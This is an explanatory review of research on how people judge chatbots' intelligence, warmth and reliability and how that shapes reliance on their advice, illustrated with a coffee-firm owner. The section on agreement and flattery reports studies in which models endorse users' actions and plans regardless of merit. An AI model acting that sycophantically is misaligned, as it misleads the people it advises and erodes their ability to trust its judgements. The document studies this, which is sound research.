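The Godspeed questionnaires, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for research on robots, include a scale of perceived intelligence. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 on five pairs of opposites: incompetent and competent, ignorant and knowledgeable, irresponsible and responsible, unintelligent and intelligent, and foolish and sensible. A separate scale of likeability has pairs such as unfriendly and friendly. Studies of LLMs use similar wording. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), for example, asked people in interviews whether they found the model "knowledgeable and competent".

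The Godspeed items cover judgement as well as knowledge. Someone who considers a chatbot well informed but reckless in its advice would rate it high on "knowledgeable" and low on "responsible", and the difference would not show in the average.

Another method is to ask people which mental states they think a system is capable of. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten concerned intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten concerned feelings, such as enjoyment, fear, guilt and hope. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings.

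People were asked separately whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About 43% gave the lowest possible rating, and half gave 6 or less out of 100. Ratings of consciousness rose more steeply with ratings of feelings than with ratings of intelligence. A person can therefore think ChatGPT reasons well and also doubt that it experiences anything.

Users also seem to separate competence from good character. Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026), in *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, surveyed 344 regular ChatGPT users in April 2023 and grouped the statements that people tended to answer alike. Statements about competence and satisfaction formed one group, statements about honesty, sincerity and acting in the user's best interest formed a second, and statements about a sense of personal connection formed a third. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, integrity and benevolence were in the same group,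 and ability was in another. Gerling and colleagues called the second group "Trust in AI", so a user could score low on it while thinking ChatGPT excellent at its job. The respondents were mostly young Europeans who could program, and the statements may group differently for other people.

| | What it concerns | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | How well someone thinks the chatbot knows, reasons and plans | Ratings of knowledge, memory and planning |
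| Perceived consciousness | Whether someone thinks the chatbot has experiences | A single rating from 1 to 100 |
| Perceived warmth | How friendly and well-meaning the chatbot seems | Ratings of friendliness |
| Accuracy | How often the chatbot is right | Comparison with known answers |

Accuracy is a property of the chatbot's answers, while the other three are beliefs, and two people who read the same answer can differ on all three.

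### Advice that people thought came from ChatGPT

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs predict how people use advice. In July and August 2024, the same 410 people answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. About half did this task before rating ChatGPT's mental states, and the rest did it afterwards.

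The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people's own first answers, so on average the adviser was no better than they were.

The advice differed from participants' first answers on 38.6% of the questions, or about 15 of the 40. Participants switched in 58.3% of these disagreements. Their final answers were right 63.1% of the time, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

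So much switching achieved so little because participants accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. With only two options, exactly one answer is right in any disagreement. Participants and advice were about equally accurate, so each was right in about half of the disagreements. The averages imply that a typical participant switched nine times, about 4.6 times to the right answer and 4.4 times to the wrong one. People therefore accepted about 60% of the right advice that contradicted them and 57% of the wrong advice.

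Participants also could not benefit from compromise, as people can with numerical estimates, because there is no midpoint between Colombia and Germany. To gain from the advice, they would have had to change their answers when they were guessing and keep them when they knew they were right.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who thought it had little capacity for feelings, the switching rate was about three percentage points higher for each extra ten points of rated intelligence. People who thought it had more capacity for feelings switched less, though this relationship was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional system to be volatile or biased. Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one.

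People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. Stated trust in the advice on this task correlated with switching at 0.58, compared with 0.35 for the health-advice questionnaire TAIGHA. But people answered the trust question at the end, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

The accuracy of the advice had almost no correlation with how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was (0.05). The figure was much the same (0.06) among those who rated ChatGPT after seeing all 40 pieces of advice. This suggests that people arrived with an opinion of ChatGPT and that the advice did little to change it. It doesn't show that people ignore evidence of error, because they got no feedback on which answers were right, and people may learn more when they do.

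Their opinion may also have been reasonable. The real ChatGPT would probably have estimated country populations much better than a randomly chosen participant, and people would then have gained by switching. Because the advice was falsely labeled, its quality didn't reflect ChatGPT's ability. The experiment shows that people who see a chatbot as more intelligent follow more of its advice even when the advice doesn't merit it, but it can't show how often this happens with a real chatbot.

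Frequent chatbot users were not detectably more likely to switch, although in Enock and Margetts's UK survey, regular use was by far the strongest predictor of stated trust. Familiarity may affect what people say about chatbots more than how they treat a particular piece of advice.

### From seeming intelligent to being right

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice because it seems intelligent is relying on an argument like this:

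1. The chatbot's answer is fluent, organised and knowledgeable.
2. A system that produces such answers is intelligent.
3. An intelligent system is usually right about problems like mine.
4. The system has the information it needs to solve my problem.
5. So its advice on my problem is probably right.

People seldom state the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it.

Suppose the coffee firm now has 200 subscribers who pay £12 a month, and its owner asks a chatbot whether to raise the price to £14. She doesn't mention her costs, and the chatbot has never seen her accounts. It replies with four clear paragraphs on premium positioning and customer loyalty, and recommends the increase. If a quarter of the subscribers would cancel at the new price, leaving 150, whether the increase raises her profit depends on what each subscription costs her to supply.

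| Monthly cost per subscriber | Profit at £12 with 200 subscribers | Profit at £14 with 150 subscribers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £800 | £900 | Raise the price |
| £4 | £1,600 | £1,500 | Keep the price |

The chatbot would have written the same four paragraphs in both cases, so the owner cannot tell from their quality which row of the table describes her situation.

The first premise is true here, and the second is reasonable, though a correct solution to a problem the owner could check would be better evidence of intelligence than good prose. The third is less certain. Ability is specific to a domain, as Mayer and colleagues argue, so the owner must use the tasks she has seen the chatbot do to guess how well it will do one she hasn't seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls the way people make such guesses the "human generalization function".

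The fourth premise is false, because even an intelligent chatbot can't know a cost that nobody has mentioned. If it must answer yes or no without the firm's figures, it can only go by what is true of similar firms. If a price increase would be profitable for 60% of those firms, the advice to raise the price is right 60% of the time, however capable the model is.

A defender of the argument could reply that a chatbot's success with many kinds of problem gives a user some reason to expect it to solve the next one. For example, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Tim de Silva and colleagues found that LLMs generally give good long-term financial advice, although its quality varies substantially.

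This evidence also gets stronger as models improve. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned an experiment around questions that LLMs had previously answered badly. They found that current models could answer most of these questions, so they had to write harder ones. Users who formed their opinion of chatbots on older models may now underrate them.

A more capable chatbot is also more likely to notice that it needs the owner's costs, and to ask for them or give a conditional answer. It could tell her that the increase pays if she loses fewer than a third of her subscribers at a cost of £8, or fewer than a fifth at a cost of £4. If she gave it access to her accounts, it could look up the cost itself.

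The reply works well for questions that depend mostly on general knowledge, such as how to calculate a profit margin. When a question depends on the firm's own figures, perceived intelligence is a good reason to consult the chatbot, but not to accept an answer that doesn't use those figures. The owner doesn't need to be an expert on pricing to check whether the chatbot used them.

### How much warmth adds to trust

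Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence separately by instructing a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to display a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each. They did the same with cognitive empathy and with affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings). Each of the 115 participants had 18 exchanges about biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

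| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on trust | Effect on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 points | No reliable effect |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable effect | +0.5 |

Competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did, while warmth mainly made the chatbot seem human. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust, but raising it further added little.

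The competence result is partly reassuring. A chatbot instructed to show minimal competence presumably gave visibly worse answers, so people were right to trust it less. But the result doesn't show whether people would also trust a chatbot less when its poor answers look good. The participants were also young, averaging 21 years old, and Kadambi and colleagues measured how much they said they trusted the chatbot, not how much they relied on it.

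The paper's abstract reports that personal topics such as relationships amplified the effects. The detailed results are less clear, because topic explained little of the variation and no difference between particular topics remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

*How to build trust in answers given by Generative AI* (2024), a survey about financial questions, found that human-like interaction built trust when the question was vague but not when it was specific. Accuracy and usefulness built trust in both cases. One possible reason for the difference is that people can more easily judge the answer to a specific question, such as what interest a savings account pays. If the coffee firm's owner asks how she should think about her spare cash, she has less to judge the answer by, so the chatbot's manner may affect her trust more.

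### Warmth and the decision to verify

A friendly manner could do more harm if it discouraged people from checking the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. Some used a neutral chatbot, and the others used one that gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

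Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked sources other than AI. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 people did it for all six questions and 63 did it for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds, so a person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Even so, accuracy did not fall reliably. Each question had three wrong options, and switching from one wrong option to another does not lower accuracy.

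Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to reliance by increasing agreement with incorrect answers, but their estimates suggest that it may make people more inclined to agree whether or not the answer is correct. Warmth increased agreement with correct answers almost as much as with incorrect ones (0.66 against 0.72 in log-odds), although the effect for correct answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the effect for incorrect answers narrowly passed it. The effect across all answers also missed the threshold, so the finding needs to be replicated.

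The difference in warmth was also modest. People rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.7, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

The strongest predictor of rejecting the chatbot's answer was how difficult people thought the question was for it, which mattered more than the chatbot's manner. This rating reflects perceived reliability on one task rather than general intelligence. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. However, they gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found a mistake.

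### Machines, tools and companions

How others describe chatbots also affects what people believe about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and one presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

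The companion video led people to attribute greater mental capacities to LLMs. On a seven-point scale, its viewers rated LLMs' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and their emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 1.6.

Perceiving LLMs as more intelligent did not lead people to report more trust in them. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in LLMs' output at 4.3, compared with 4.8 for those who watched the tool video. Telling people what a tool is good for may reassure them more than telling them it has a mind.

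Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample and measured reliance. The 604 participants answered eight two-option factual questions after reading responses from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

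The companion video again raised the capacities people attributed to LLMs, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. People agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. This does not necessarily contradict Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who perceived more intelligence took more advice, because the video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point out of seven. If the relationship in the population experiment applied here, that would increase reliance by roughly three percentage points, too little for Chen and colleagues to detect reliably. The video also made LLMs seem more emotional, which may have reduced reliance.

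The machine video specifically reduced agreement with responses that contradicted themselves. Participants overall agreed with 62% of contradictory responses and 85% of consistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the contradictory responses, though they relied on Theta about as much as the others overall. Thinking of an LLM as a machine may help people notice when its answer contradicts itself. It would not protect them from consistent but wrong answers, and people in this study agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

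### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is distinct from warmth, although the two can look alike. A chatbot can disagree in a friendly tone or endorse a bad plan in a flat one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. One test used Reddit posts about personal conflicts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of these cases on average. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did across the study.

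In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version became about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

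This preference need not come from vanity, since a person who believes she is right will think that an adviser who agrees with her has good judgement. But a sycophantic adviser would agree whether or not she was right, so its agreement is weak evidence that she is.

Suppose the coffee firm's owner thinks her plan for a Christmas campaign has a 50% chance of being good. A critical adviser approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If that adviser approves hers, the chance that it is good rises to 73%, which is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3). The owner may find a sycophantic chatbot more agreeable to work with, but if it approves 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, its approval raises the chance only to 51%.

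Some users have discovered for themselves that chatbots can be sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it by proposing weak business ideas, and called it a "yes man" when it supported them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed to suit them. ChatGPT's praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation after realising that it praised people routinely.

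The researchers searched for words connected with sycophancy, so the collection can't show what share of users notice it. By a rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9% was negative. Some people valued the affirmation as emotional support. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical.

The Reddit users who complained had lost trust in ChatGPT, while Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic model more. Whether people notice the flattery may explain the difference. A chatbot can seem perceptive when it agrees with someone once, but people notice the flattery when it calls every question brilliant. Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic.

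Longer use doesn't always reduce a chatbot's appeal, however. In an experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. Participants generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for more than half of the effect, whereas greater certainty did not account for it. This suggests that people may return to a flattering chatbot because they feel understood, without thinking it any more intelligent.

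### Perceived intelligence and use for business or finance

Managers who think chatbots are intelligent might use them more for strategy, marketing campaigns or financial decisions. A brief search found no study that measured both perceived intelligence and reported use for these purposes in the same people.

Participants in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reported whether they had used AI for personal finance, then read financial advice and rated the source's knowledge, their trust in the advice and how comfortable they would feel following it. These ratings come close to measuring perceived intelligence and reliance on advice. But rating one source's knowledge is narrower than judging how well chatbots reason and plan, and people can feel comfortable with advice without acting on it.

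Evidence about general use is easier to find. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students and found that frequent users rated ChatGPT's expertise more highly. Perceived expertise also correlated more strongly with overall trust than any other quality in the survey. Managers who use chatbots for campaigns may well think them more intelligent too.

Such a correlation would not show which factor causes the other, just as the link between regular use and trust did not in the UK survey. A third factor might also cause both. For example, a manager who mostly writes and summarises would have more occasions to use a chatbot and would see it doing the tasks it does best.

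Chen and colleagues' second experiment provides a little evidence about how using a chatbot affects people's beliefs about LLMs. Some participants answered questions with Theta's help before rating the mental capacities of LLMs, and others gave their ratings first. Among those who had watched the companion or tool video, people who had already worked with Theta rated LLMs' cognitive capacities 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. The difference was not reliable across all participants. Theta was also wrong half the time, so a more accurate system might have had the opposite effect. A company could test this more directly by giving a randomly chosen half of its marketing staff a chatbot for a month and then asking everyone how intelligent they think it is.

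## How users judge whether the advice is right

Perceived intelligence is a broad opinion of what a chatbot can do. To decide whether to follow a particular answer, a person needs a narrower estimate called perceived reliability, which is how often she expects the chatbot to be right on the task at hand. The coffee firm's owner might expect it to be right 99% of the time when adding up invoices, 80% when forecasting next month's subscribers and 55% when picking the slogan that will sell best.

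A user can estimate how likely a chatbot's answer is to be right from its track record, meaning how its earlier answers to similar questions turned out, or from cues in the answer itself, such as a confident tone or a list of sources. She can use the track record only if she finds out which earlier answers were right. Cues are useful only if they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

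### Learning from a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

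In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time (the "helpful" adviser), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The main result is the share of participants who then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | People advised | Feedback after each conversation | Fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
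|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, LLM adviser | 140 adults | Yes | One they were sure about | 90% | 55% | – |
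| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | One they were sure about | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much more on an adviser that had been right, but without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The unhelpful adviser's lead in the third experiment (48% against 38%) could be due to chance.

The fifth piece of advice in that experiment was always wrong, so the 67% who followed the helpful adviser gave up a right answer. Participants had been 95% sure of that answer, on average. Deferring was still sensible given what they had seen. The researchers had picked four earlier questions on which each participant was confident but right only twice, and the feedback revealed this. Participants with the helpful adviser had therefore seen it get all four right while they got only two.

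The 61% who followed the unhelpful adviser in the first experiment are harder to defend. They had just learned that it was wrong four times in a row, and random switching would have produced only about 40%. A fluent argument seems to remain somewhat persuasive to people who have no firm answer of their own, even when its source has a terrible record.

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting a wrong answer did not make them warier of the adviser later. In the second experiment, participants estimated that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally often.

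### Why trust began high

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time, including conversations in which the two sides agreed from the start. The gap was wider when the two sides disagreed in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. In those cases, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%.

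After four right answers, GPT-5's share rose only to 90%, a change that could be due to chance. After two right and two wrong answers, it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in LLMs starts high and falls when they see errors.

A high starting point is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, as if she had already seen it get nine out of ten answers right. Four more right answers would raise her estimate to 93% (13 out of 14), while four wrong ones would lower it to 64% (9 out of 14). Without feedback, she doesn't learn which answers were right, so her estimate stays at 90%. The high starting point may come from experience, since many participants had presumably used chatbots before. Nobody told them what the adviser was, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

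A good record did little for the human advisers, possibly because they explained right answers badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

These experiments show what feedback can do, but not how often chatbots mislead people in practice. The researchers instructed the models to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to invent facts, whereas an ordinary chatbot is meant to answer correctly and its errors are unintended. The questions were puzzles with two options, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used older adults recruited online and had no comparison group without feedback.

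Real track records are also harder to interpret than four straight failures. Suppose the owner checks 20 of a chatbot's answers. She should expect one error if it is right 95% of the time, and three if it is right 85% of the time. But in about 18% of such checks, the less accurate chatbot would make no more than one error. A short record can therefore reveal a very bad chatbot, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from a very good one.

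### How well people read an answer

When people don't know a chatbot's track record, they must judge its answers from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the first part of the study, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it had internally assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display.

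The comparison used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

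All three models are now old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models varied widely in confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on such questions, which would leave readers fewer errors to catch but wouldn't by itself make the remaining ones easier to spot.

### Confident tone and length

In the second part of the study, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. Readers' confidence in the answers fell with each lower level of stated certainty. A confident tone therefore raised trust even though the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

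Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that tone had much less effect. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about problems such as heartburn and chest pain, some confident and some tentative. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. Readers may notice uncertainty when a chatbot says "I am not sure" but not when it only writes in a cautious style.

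Accuracy mattered much more in that study, where trust was about two points out of seven lower for inaccurate advice. Only 11% of people thought the inaccurate advice on heartburn was accurate, compared with 36% for a headache with disturbed vision, perhaps because people already know something about heartburn. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and the 15 exchanges did not vary tone and accuracy independently.

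Longer explanations raise users' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations with short ones and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were more confident in the longer answers, but their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

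### Explanations

Longer answers usually contain more reasons, which should help readers find mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons have this effect. In their main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictitious LLM that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

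The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with the LLM. The third shows how often they would be right overall at the LLM's actual accuracy, and the fourth shows the projected rate if the LLM had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy, LLM right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, LLM right 90% of the time |
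|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree whether the LLM was right or wrong, so it mainly raised trust. It also made them less curious. When the answer was right and came without sources, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was one. (People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones when they had nothing else to go on because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

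Agreeing more often with an LLM can help or harm users, depending on how accurate it is. Sources alone gave the best results when the LLM was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, users are projected to do better with an explanation as well, since agreeing would usually be correct. Someone who accepted every answer would do better still, with 90% right. A cue that doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore still help those who would otherwise reject too much good advice.

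The explanations in this experiment gave reasons for an answer, but the model may have reached that answer in a different way. In Kim and colleagues' earlier interviews, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations reflected how it works at least partly accurately. Three others, all with technical knowledge of LLMs, firmly rejected the idea.

### Citations

The presence of a citation suggests to a user that evidence exists, and reading the cited source lets her see whether it supports the answer.

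The mere presence of citations raises trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of US adults. Participants trusted results with reference links more than results without them, and trusted them just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations again raised trust, but five raised it no more than one.

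However, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when the citations were taken at random from other participants' questions. Readers could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, so they could easily notice a mismatch, such as a gardening address under an answer about the Moon. They couldn't spot an invented reference on the right subject this way, which may be why Li and Aral found that such references didn't reduce trust.

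Reading the cited sources can help people judge an answer's accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were real and mostly accurate, people who opened one when the LLM was wrong gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways, and most of them were still wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations on only about 10% of the answers that had any.

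Outside experiments, chatbots have often given users no source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed real conversations with several chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Of about 369,000 answers containing a claim or recommendation that the user could check, 32% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% gave a web address. In 71% of their replies, users carried on without asking for support or disputing the answer.

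The records leave out some checking, because they don't show whether people clicked on links or looked things up elsewhere. Biswas and Lin also point out a weakness in the checking they could see, which is that a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets reassurance from the same system that made the claim.

People's trust in a chatbot's citations may affect how much they trust it overall. In the student survey *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, respondents trusted ChatGPT less for producing citations than for almost anything else. Yet those who trusted its citations were the most likely to trust it overall.

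### Contradictions and changing answers

A contradiction within an answer is a useful sign of error, since incompatible statements can't both be true. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Most people missed or overlooked the contradictions. They agreed with these explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong ones. With only three contradictory explanations, though, the difference could partly reflect the questions themselves.

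An LLM can also contradict itself when asked the same question twice, because it picks its words partly at random. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, 19 people each saw a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question. Some took agreement within a set as a sign of accuracy, but one participant thought that a variety of answers showed how much the model knew. The small study found no significant difference in trust ratings.

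Agreement among an LLM's answers to the same question carries some information about their accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79, over 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a method that measures how much the meaning of those answers varies. That is well above the 0.6 that readers achieved from single explanations.

But a model can also repeat the same mistake. One of the questions for the 19 participants was which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive has a sister, so the answer is Clarissa. In a set of ten answers that the researchers reproduce, eight began by naming Keira. Anyone who went by the majority would have been wrong, though several of those eight answers contradicted themselves a sentence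 or two later. Current models would rarely fail this puzzle, but the same thing can happen with any question that a model reliably gets wrong.

### Expressed uncertainty

If confident wording raises trust regardless of accuracy, the obvious remedy is for a chatbot to use less confident wording when its internal confidence is low. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in their data where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the true figure.

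However, the participants' own answers did not improve. Learning that advice is doubtful helps most when a person has another source to rely on, and most participants knew too little about the subject to find a better answer themselves. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

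A chatbot's stated confidence is also limited by how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time and says "I'm 75% sure" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its user can't tell which quarter of the answers is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model with a 25% error rate. To reduce that rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

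Showing users how uncertain an AI is can have unexpected effects. Li and Aral coloured parts of search results to show where the AI had high or low confidence, and people trusted the results less even when the colour indicated high confidence. Mentioning confidence at all may remind readers that the AI could be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer also led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking the answer themselves.

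Biswas and Lin found that in everyday conversations, users were slightly more likely to respond to hedged wording by asking for support than by disputing the answer.

### An organisation's backing

Many people use chatbots provided by a bank, an airline or an employer, and may take the organisation's name as a guarantee that the advice is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how users handle errors by these chatbots. It reports little direct evidence and describes the effect of a branded interface as understudied. In the student survey, ChatGPT's reputation did not significantly predict trust once the researchers controlled for qualities such as expertise, but the students were rating a general chatbot, not one provided by their university.

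An organisation can make its chatbot more accurate by connecting it to verified documents or having staff review its answers, but customers can't tell from the organisation's name alone whether it has done so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

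Backing may therefore give customers a good reason other than accuracy to rely on an answer, since somebody else may have to pay if it is wrong. The coffee firm's owner has no such assurance when a general chatbot advises her on what to charge.

### When the outcome is late or never arrives

Feedback made the difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and tasks vary greatly in how much of it they provide.

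| Task for the coffee firm's chatbot | When the owner learns whether it was right | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Write a spreadsheet formula | At once, by trying it on known figures | An error that appears only in unusual cases |
| Forecast next month's subscribers | In a month | One lucky or unlucky month |
| Plan a Christmas campaign | In January, and then only roughly | Weather, competitors and the economy |
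| Choose between growth and a steady margin | Perhaps never | She sees only the path she took |

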